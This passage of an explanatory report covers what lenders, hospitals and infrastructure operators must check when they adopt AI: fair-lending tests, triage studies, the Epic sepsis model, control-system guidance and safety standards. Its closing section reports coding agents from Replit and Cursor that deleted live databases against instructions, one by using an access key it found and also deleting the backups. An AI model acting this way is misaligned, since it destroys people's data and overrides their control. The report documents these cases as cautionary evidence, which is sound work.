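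After launch, the lender also needs to compare real outcomes across groups. Outside mortgage lending, US rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants about their race, so a lender may have to estimate it. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of one online lender, did this with a standard method that estimates the probability of each race from a person's surname and address. The lender's risk model was not a language model.

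The results also show why a lender should compare groups' default rates at the same score, as well as their approval rates. The researchers predicted that giving a risk model access to race and gender would lower the approval rate for Black borrowers by more than 3 percentage points and raise the rates for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers by about 1 point. US law would not let the lender use such a model, but the prediction suggests that an approval gap can understate or overstate unfairness, depending on how well the scores predict repayment in each group.

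### Giving reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending, gives applicants who are refused credit the right to an explanation. As Agarwal and colleagues explain, Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. Citing its internal standards isn't enough. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires further notices, for instance when a refusal is based on a credit report.

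A language model can write a refusal letter that sounds specific, but the reasons it gives may have little to do with the decision. In the Agarwal study, Llama-Open-Finance-8B often cited applicants' credit history even though the prompt contained no credit information. The study compared applications from Black neighbourhoods in Georgia with copies that substituted a white neighbourhood. When both versions were refused, the model cited credit history for 52.6% of the originals and 45.9% of the copies.

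Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions but a large one in the reasons it gave for refusals. Among the New York applications it refused in both versions, it chose "Other" for 51.3% of those from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% of the copies. An applicant who learns that their debts are too high can pay some off or point out a mistake, but one who is told only "Other" has nothing to correct. Three of the four models also used "Other" more unevenly when the researchers told them to follow fair-lending law, so an attempt to reduce bias could make refusal letters less useful to the people it was meant to protect.

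How a lender checks its letters depends on what made the decision. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) distinguishes between a model that puts an existing ranking of factors into words and one that has to identify the factors itself. The first task is much easier to check. If a conventional credit score produced the refusal, the lender can compare the letter with the factors that lowered the score and reject any letter that adds or omits an important one.

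If the language model recommended the refusal, the lender has no such list, but it can still change the facts named in the letter and run the application again. Suppose the letter gives high debts and a short employment history as the reasons. The lender can lower the debts and lengthen the employment history in a test copy. If the model still recommends refusal, the letter has probably left out a principal reason. If the changes bring the application no closer to approval, the stated reasons may not have been the real ones. Where a loan officer makes the final decision, the letter has to give the officer's reasons, which may differ from the model's.

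### Which kinds of discrimination the law covers

US fair-lending law has traditionally recognised two kinds of discrimination. "Disparate treatment" means treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. "Disparate impact" means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more than others without adequate justification. A model that rejects an applicant because of a Black-sounding name comes close to disparate treatment. If a model misreads irregular payslips more often than regular ones, and one ethnic group has more irregular work, the harm looks more like disparate impact.

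In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That July, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from Regulation B, so a lender needs to check the regulation's current text. The proposed change would leave disparate treatment illegal and would not repeal other laws, such as the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this act allows disparate-impact claims.

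States can also act against lenders. In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that included disparate impact from its AI underwriting. A lender that stopped testing for uneven errors because federal examiners no longer asked about them could still face a claim under state law, and it would keep losing good customers.

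### What US bank supervisors now expect

For 15 years, US banks managed the risks of their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. It called for "effective challenge", meaning that informed people with enough independence and influence should question a model and be able to get it changed. On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance.

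The new guidance covers how banks develop, validate and monitor models, but it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

The guidance therefore applies to the example lender's credit score, which is a conventional statistical model, but not to the language model that supplies the score's income figure. *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* reports that, for models from outside suppliers, the guidance calls for validation by the bank or an outside party, continued monitoring, and a record of any customisation. A sensible lender would apply the same steps to the language model, because even a well-validated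 score can't correct a wrong income figure.

An opinion article in American Banker supported removing a framework that did not fit language models, but warned against leaving nothing in its place. It predicted that examiners would still ask banks how they tested and challenged these systems. By June, according to Quartz (2026), examiners were already applying existing rules on models, suppliers and consumer protection to banks' AI. They wanted banks to have a plan for leaving a supplier whose system was compromised, and paid particular attention to whether AI tools used data they had no permission to access.

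The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title comes from a recent executive order, but the framework uses the term to mean what US law already calls artificial intelligence, together with its expected progress. The framework covers credit decisions, and the OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic AI than to conventional models.

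Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what examiners may consider. A bank might document what a system is for, which data it may use, which actions it may take and when a person must step in. It might assess each use before launch and after important changes, looking at the consequences of a wrong decision, whether the bank can reverse it and how much the system does alone. A person could approve each output, or monitor the system with a practical ability to intervene. The bank could monitor for rare but harmful errors as well as average performance.

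The framework groups testing, supplier risk, documentation, internal audit and independent challenge under "assurance", which is meant to provide evidence that controls keep working. The OCC suggests more independent validation for uses with more serious consequences. For a loan recommendation, that would favour a review by people who neither built the process nor depend on its launch.

None of this is binding. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use the document to assess themselves. The document also does not cover lenders that the OCC does not supervise, including many online lenders. But a national bank now has a good idea of what an examiner might ask, and the laws on discrimination and refusal letters apply to it whatever technology it uses.

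### Consequences or capability?

The OCC suggests that banks base their controls on what could happen if a system fails or someone misuses it, rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. It says, for example, that a simple, rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. OpenAI's capability thresholds, by contrast, do not depend on how a customer uses the model.

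The developer's capability rating and the lender's risk rating each suit the organisation that uses them, but neither can replace the other. A small, old model could be well below every capability threshold in a developer's framework and still need the lender's strictest controls if it refused applicants automatically.

Capability still matters to a lender, because a very capable agent with access to the customer database and payment system may be able to do much more damage than its assigned task suggests. The OCC framework partly accounts for this by treating an agent's permissions and access to tools as possible routes for an attack. A lender can limit the risk by giving a document-reading model access only to the documents.

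Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, combines the two approaches. Under its principles on model risk, in force since May 2024, banks should rank models by both their importance to the business and their complexity. Complexity can include how difficult a model is to explain and how likely it is to be biased. The principles also define a model more broadly than the US guidance, which covers only methods that produce quantitative estimates. In Britain, the output can be qualitative, so a written summary of a loan file could count. The principles apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, which leaves out many smaller lenders.

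## What must a hospital check for itself?

Before relying on a triage tool, a hospital needs to know how often the tool under-triages patients and how often it over-triages them. Under-triage means directing a patient to less urgent care than they need, such as telling someone with a heart attack to see a doctor next week. Over-triage means directing a patient to more urgent care than they need, such as sending someone with a cold to the emergency department.

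### Two errors with different costs

Under-triage can kill the patient, while over-triage mostly uses up staff time and beds. Over-triage can also do serious harm if it fills the emergency department, because the sickest patients may then wait longer.

A hospital can turn its judgment of how bad each error is into a cut-off. Suppose it considers one missed emergency as bad as 49 unnecessary emergency visits. It should then send a patient to emergency care whenever the chance of an emergency is above 2%. If it considers a missed emergency only nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the cut-off rises to 10%. The right ratio depends partly on how crowded the emergency department is and how quickly a patient sent home could return.

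A single accuracy figure can hide both missed emergencies and unnecessary emergency referrals. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy across six models, but half of its 50 test cases needed immediate emergency care. A tool that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%. In a hospital where 5% of patients had emergencies, a tool that sent nobody there would miss every emergency and still score 95%.

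The hospital also needs to know how well its own staff triage patients, because if it compared a tool with perfect triage, it might reject one that would improve on its current process. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same urgency level as physicians for 53% of children, ChatGPT 4o for 76% and Grok 3 for 47%. These figures measure agreement with physicians, who can also be wrong, rather than how the children fared.

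### What people did with a good model

The strongest evidence that a model's test score doesn't predict results in use comes from a randomised study at Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical scenarios to assess as if they were the patient. Participants named possible conditions and chose one of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

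When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing a response, and worse at naming conditions.

Much of the information was lost in the conversations between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and participants often left it out of their final answer. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, models told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie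 down in a dark room.

Common model tests would have missed these problems. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which the people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results showed no relationship to which scenarios real people found difficult.

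The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models are now more than two years old. Participants were also imagining symptoms they didn't have. But the models could already name the right conditions, so more medical knowledge alone would not solve the problem, though better questions from a newer model might. A hospital that wants to put a chatbot on its website should therefore test it with people who resemble its patients, including those who describe their symptoms badly.

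### Consumer chatbots and emergencies in 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians. The study ran each case 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose among four levels of urgency.

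ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of its responses about clear emergencies, where it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its advice was too urgent in 65% of its responses about patients who could have stayed at home, although it sent none of them to the emergency department. When relatives played down the symptoms in borderline cases, its advice changed 13% of the time, compared with 3% without such comments.

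The 52% figure comes from four cases covering two conditions: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another test, of four textbook emergencies including stroke and anaphylaxis, the chatbot made no under-triage errors in 128 responses. It seems to have had more trouble with patients who could still talk normally but were likely to get worse.

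Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the original cases on six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not on ChatGPT Health itself. Their results on the four emergency cases depended heavily on how they asked the question.

| Format | Under-triage on the four emergency cases |
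|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt, answered with a letter | 17% |
| Message in a patient's words, answered in ordinary prose | 50% |
| The same message, answered with a letter | 21% |

In every prose answer counted as an error, the graders had scored the advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". But the models had typically told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if their glucose was high or they couldn't measure it. A doctor who checked a sample of the answers considered most of them safe, and disagreed with the original study's view that the asthma case clearly needed emergency care.

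The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general. But the models had trouble with the symptoms-only asthma case in every format, and most of their answers recommended less urgent care than the emergency department. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also caution that their study can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how graders scored it. A hospital should test a chatbot in the format its patients will use, and judge the advice only after the patient has answered the chatbot's questions.

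More recent models still make this kind of error. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of its 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. With so few responses, the true rates could be quite different, but a hospital would need to rule out even an 8% error rate before letting a chatbot turn patients away.

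### Penda Health's AI Consult

The results look better when a clinician uses the model and the clinic designs the process around it. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes and decisions during a visit.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians, about half of whom had a decision-support tool called AI Consult. Doctors reviewed a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

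Penda put a lot of work into making the tool usable. Clinicians had to request advice from an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically whenever a clinician finished an important part of the record. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for advice the clinician could open, and red for a serious concern that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. Penda adjusted these levels after testing produced too many red alerts, and rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds on average.

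Even then, clinicians at first left the concern behind a red alert unresolved almost as often as colleagues who never saw the alerts. Penda measured how often each clinician did this, shared the results with them, and had respected colleagues coach them. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, and stayed at about 40% in the group without the tool. During the first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only about 4%, a difference that could have been chance. After the coaching and software changes, it reduced them by 13% with the same model. The study can't show how much each change contributed, but a hospital that bought only the model would probably not get the same result.

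### Better notes, but healthier patients?

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at Penda's clinics to test whether the tool affected patients' health (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

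The tool did improve clinicians' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, as rated by experts who read the records. It also lowered antibiotic costs by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model. The researchers found no sign that it harmed anyone, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

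A rare benefit would be just as hard to detect. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinician, Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping to catch an infant's heart defect that might otherwise have been missed. One such catch could matter a great deal to a family without changing the average in a trial of this size.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts in the trial and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified 72% of the time. Clinicians were given added incentives to use the tool in the earlier study but not in this trial. That may explain part of the difference between the two results, but the studies also measured different things.

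In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) suggest that judging a tool only from the patient notes can make it look better than it is. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers examined patients, wrote a care plan and then revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor then examined and treated each patient, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which, while other doctors read only the notes.

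The doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but those who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led to fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. The model could work only with what the health worker had written down. Giving it the symptoms the doctor had recorded improved its feedback, but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

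The health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful. But they followed only about a third of the recommendations, and they were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. A hospital therefore can't judge a tool by staff satisfaction or tidier records. It should ask someone who has examined the patient to assess the advice, or it should compare the advice with the patient's outcome.

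### The Epic sepsis model

Before language models arrived, hospitals had already learned the danger of relying on a seller's figures. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, released a conventional statistical model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, and hundreds of American hospitals installed the model.

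Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2021, outside researchers reported 0.63. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined several outside studies and found 0.65, with large differences between hospitals.

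One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected. Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed this and other problems. It also let each hospital adjust the model using data from its own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits. It did better than the first at all four health systems. To compare them, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each system.

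| Health system | Area under the curve | Score that caught 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The right cut-off varied widely even though each system had already adjusted the model to its own patients.

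The measured workload also depends on how alerts are counted. The table's percentages include each patient once, however many alerts the model raises. If each alert is counted separately and judged by whether sepsis followed within four hours, staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case. A hospital comparing products should ask which method the seller used.

Outside testing led to a better product, but only years after hospitals had started using the first version. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without validating them on their own patients.

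### When does the law treat the software as a medical device?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress excluded decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains the first, which rules out software that analyses medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. The software must also work with ordinary medical information, support a health professional's decision rather than make it, and let the professional independently review the reasons for each recommendation.

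The exemption doesn't cover software for patients or caregivers. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's existing policies still apply to software that meets the definition of a device, including software for these users. Whether a general chatbot meets that definition depends largely on its maker's intended use, and makers commonly state that their chatbots aren't meant for diagnosis or treatment.

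The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer a clinician several options, partly to keep the clinician from just accepting the computer's answer. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA will now generally not take action against a product that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other criteria. The FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules in these cases, and it could reverse that choice without a new law.

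Triage tools don't clearly qualify for the exemption. A nurse with forty seconds per patient can hardly review the reasons for a ranking, and the FDA's 2022 guidance treated sepsis alarm software as a device. A hospital should ask the seller in writing whether its product is a device and, if not, how it meets each criterion for the exemption.

European law has no equivalent exemption for software that a professional can check. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. Software that informs such decisions generally needs approval from a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices. The requirements are stricter where the possible harm is greater. A hospital that builds a tool for its own patients can avoid some of these requirements, but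 it must still meet general safety standards and justify why no product on the market would do.

The EU's AI Act also lists systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk, which brings further duties on data, documentation and human oversight. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these duties, so a hospital needs to check which currently apply.

### Who checks an exempt product?

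If a product falls within the American exemption, the FDA doesn't review it before sale. The seller may test it, and a private body may certify it, but neither is likely to have tested it on a particular hospital's patients. The law relies heavily on the clinician who reads the recommendation. The Kenyan and Nigerian results suggest that clinicians often ignore good advice and struggle to recognize bad advice. People also tend to defer to automated advice. Most of the checking therefore falls to the hospital.

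The safest way to begin is to run the tool without showing staff its output. Penda did this for clinicians without access to AI Consult, recording the alerts they would have seen. A hospital can have the tool score arriving patients while nurses triage them as usual, then look for patients whom the tool ranked low but who needed emergency care within a day. It should also follow up patients who left before treatment, since they may have become seriously ill elsewhere. It can then compare the tool's misses with the nurses' over the same period.

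The hospital will need to test the tool on more patients than it might expect. If the tool misses none of 50 emergencies, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, the hospital would need about 300 emergencies without a miss. If one patient in twenty has an emergency, that means scoring about 6,000 patients, which might take a small hospital months. Hospitals using the same product could combine their results, but Epic's experience suggests that each should still choose its own cut-off.

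The hospital also needs to watch what happens after launch, because a silent run can't show how nurses will respond to the tool. It could give the tool to a few nurses first and compare their missed emergencies, waiting times and unnecessary emergency referrals with those of colleagues who don't yet have it. When the seller changes the model, the hospital can run the new version silently beside the old one before switching.

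## What must an infrastructure operator check for itself?

A company that runs a grid, a water network or an industrial plant needs to know which equipment a model can affect, how quickly a mistake would take effect, and what would stop it. The answers depend mostly on how the company connects the model to its control system.

### How industrial control works

Suppose a water utility keeps a tank full for a town. A sensor measures the water level. A controller, a small computer near the pump, continuously compares the reading with a target called a setpoint and switches the pump on or off without human help. In a control room, staff watch readings from many sites, respond to alarms and change setpoints. Engineers call this equipment "operational technology", to distinguish it from the office computers that handle email and bills.

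A separate protection system takes over when ordinary control fails. For example, a float switch near the rim of a tank might cut power to the pump filling it, whatever the controller is doing. A chemical plant's protection system is more elaborate. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it shuts down the process if pressure or temperature reaches a fixed limit, which engineers call a trip. On a power grid, protective relays disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second. Protection should share as little as possible with the ordinary controls, so that one fault can't disable both.

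### Advising, scheduling or commanding

Control-room staff might use a model to explain an alarm or suggest its cause. Wrong advice causes harm only if they act on it or ignore a real alarm because of it.

A model can also prepare schedules, such as when to pump water so that the utility buys cheap electricity at night. A bad schedule might leave the tank too low for firefighters the next morning. Staff usually have hours to check a schedule and can simulate it first, but a bad one may look reasonable until the tank runs low.

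If the model issues commands, a mistake can reach the equipment in seconds. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of research on models in control systems, rates the safety guarantees as weakest where a model's output controls the equipment directly. It finds that language models rarely suit this role, except in slow processes that tolerate delay. *WaterAdmin* (2026) argues that in water networks a language model should do the high-level planning and specialised optimisation software should control the pumps and valves, because the model may propose actions that are physically impossible or break operating limits.

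According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), companies typically use language models on business networks, away from the equipment, perhaps with data exported from the control system. Older kinds of machine learning work closer to the machinery, for instance to spot a pump that is about to fail. But a company can let a model go from advising staff to almost controlling the equipment without intending to, such as when staff receive a recommendation every few minutes and approve each one with a click.

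### Infrastructure as a target

Developers' frameworks mainly cover the risk that someone will use a model to attack infrastructure, or that a misaligned model might one day sabotage it. Most barely cover the risk that a model will recommend the wrong switch by mistake, although NVIDIA's takes account of intended use.

People who work on industrial security also tend to focus on attackers. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The paper is mostly about attackers who use AI to find weaknesses and compromise industrial controllers. Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* that AI's effect on the safety and resilience of industrial operations gets far less attention than office systems and the models themselves. Lee runs a company that sells industrial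 security, so he has an interest in that conclusion.

Some defences work against both attacks and model errors. A float switch, for example, will stop the pump whether the command came from a hacker or a mistaken model. Security monitoring helps less with errors, because it is designed to detect intruders, and a model the company connected on purpose has authorised access.

### What the agencies advise

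CISA, the US agency for infrastructure security, wrote its December 2025 guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance covers ordinary mistakes as well as attacks, and warns that a model can become less accurate as a plant changes, produce plausible but false information, or raise so many false alarms that staff miss a real one.

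The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They also advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it. Before choosing AI, a company should ask whether an established technology would do the job.

Much of the remaining advice concerns how to connect and test the model. The control system should send data to the model without giving the model a permanent connection back. Companies should test the model on separate equipment before trying it on a live plant, log its actions under its own identity, and return the plant to conventional automation or manual control if performance falls below set limits. They should also train staff to check the model against other evidence, such as a second sensor or the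 sound of a machine.

CISA recommends supplier contracts that state what AI a product contains and let the customer switch it off. It also recommends that suppliers tell customers if they discover signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A utility would find such a warning more useful than a capability rating, but it has to negotiate for it because the guidance is voluntary.

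On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced further guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, written with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first cybersecurity guidance from these five countries specifically on AI agents. The guidance covers agents in general, so a utility still needs the December document for questions about physical equipment.

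### Failure rates under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety, the use of equipment such as protection systems to prevent physical harm. It sets four safety integrity levels. Engineers choose a level according to how much the protection must reduce the risk, and each level limits how often the protection may fail.

| Safety integrity level | Protection needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Protection needed more often or constantly: dangerous failures |
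|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

Testing alone can hardly show that a language model meets the higher levels. Level 3 requires a model to fail less than once in 1,000 emergencies. To be 95% confident of that, a company would need to test the model on about 3,000 realistic emergencies without a failure. For a model in constant use, showing level 3 would take about 30 million hours (roughly 3,400 years) without a dangerous failure. The company could run thousands of simulations in parallel, but the results would be reliable only if the simulated emergencies resembled real ones. The company would also need new evidence whenever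 the developer changed the model.

Conventional safety software has the same problem with testing, so IEC 61508 relies heavily on how engineers develop it. They write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and review and test each part. Nobody can do this for a language model, because its behaviour comes from training and no particular part of the model corresponds to a requirement such as "close the valve at 3,000 kilopascals". Developers also usually build some randomness into a model's answers, so a model that passes a test once may fail it the next time.

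Standards bodies are developing guidance on AI and functional safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function, using a conventional safety function to guard equipment that AI controls, and using AI to help design safety functions. It is a technical report, which describes methods but sets no requirements. A more formal specification is in preparation, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives example applications, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

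These failure rates don't apply to a model that only advises staff, or to the staff themselves. Risk assessments in the process industries commonly assume that a person will fail to respond correctly to an alarm about one time in ten. That assumption depends on the person seeing and understanding the alarm, so if a model now filters or explains the alarms, the company has to check whether one in ten is still realistic.

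### How models did in a simulated chemical plant

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a model in charge of a plant. The test used a standard simulation of a chemical plant that becomes unstable without control. The models could change setpoints within limits, switch on control loops that engineers had already built, run approved procedures, do nothing or shut the plant down, but they could not move valves directly. Before each action took effect, other software checked it against fixed limits, and for most actions also simulated the next six hours.

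Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, for 48 simulated hours. In five of the scenarios, the right response was to do nothing.

| What supervised the plant | Trips in 39 runs | Runs with needless action, out of 15 | Average production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controllers only | 15 | 0 | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Simple written rules | 0 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 999 |
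| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 1,058 |

The models prevented most of the trips that occurred with basic controllers alone. But full conventional control prevented all of them, never acted needlessly and produced more. A company that compared the models only with basic controllers would have badly overestimated their value.

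The checking software, which assessed one action at a time and only six hours ahead, had approved every action that led to the three trips. In one run, GLM-5.2 responded to a disturbance that would have settled by itself. It made five changes in under six hours. Each was acceptable alone, but together they set off a slow swing in the plant's liquid levels. One vessel drained, and the plant tripped about seven hours after the last change.

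The models were much better at finding causes. Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort ended with the correct diagnosis in 26 of the 39 runs, compared with 3 for the written rules. This is a reason to try such a model as an adviser, although it was wrong in a third of the runs. Diagnosis would also be harder at a real plant, because Alhazmi let the models query a simulator that used the plant's exact state and the disturbance affecting it.

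### How models did on grid engineering

Grid companies plan for the loss of any single line or generator, and often study what happens if two fail together. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) asked models to find the 20 worst of 1,035 pairs of line failures on a small test grid, with time to check only 80. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 6 of the 20 on average. A simple rule, which was to check the most heavily loaded lines first, found about 10. It always found the single worst pair, which GPT-5.5 sometimes missed.

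*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) reports much better results on 41 short engineering tasks. An agent using GPT-5.5 gave a workable answer to 40 of them, and to all 41 when Trashchenkov changed the numbers. Cheaper models made serious mistakes, including a fault current a thousand times too small. A protective relay set using that figure might not work as intended in a real fault. The results show that a strong model can use engineering methods on networks with only a few connection points, but not that it can apply them to a whole grid.

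Larger problems exposed weaknesses in the software around the model. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026) built a typical grid-planning agent and gave it tasks at six levels of difficulty. The agent solved only the two easiest levels, and only on grids of up to 1,000 connection points. With a DeepSeek model, it left out part of the electrical load in half its attempts at the easiest task. The model detected the omission and tried again, but the software treated the corrected request as the old one and returned the same wrong results, a fault that a better model would not have fixed.

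None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or later models, which may do better. A utility can repeat this kind of test on its own network, using past disturbances, and compare the model with the conventional software it already owns.

### Agents that damaged live systems

These cases happened in ordinary software or business data, not in infrastructure. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a freeze, when its user had told it to change nothing. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent was doing a routine task for the startup PocketOS when it found an access key in the code and used it. The agent also deleted the backups.

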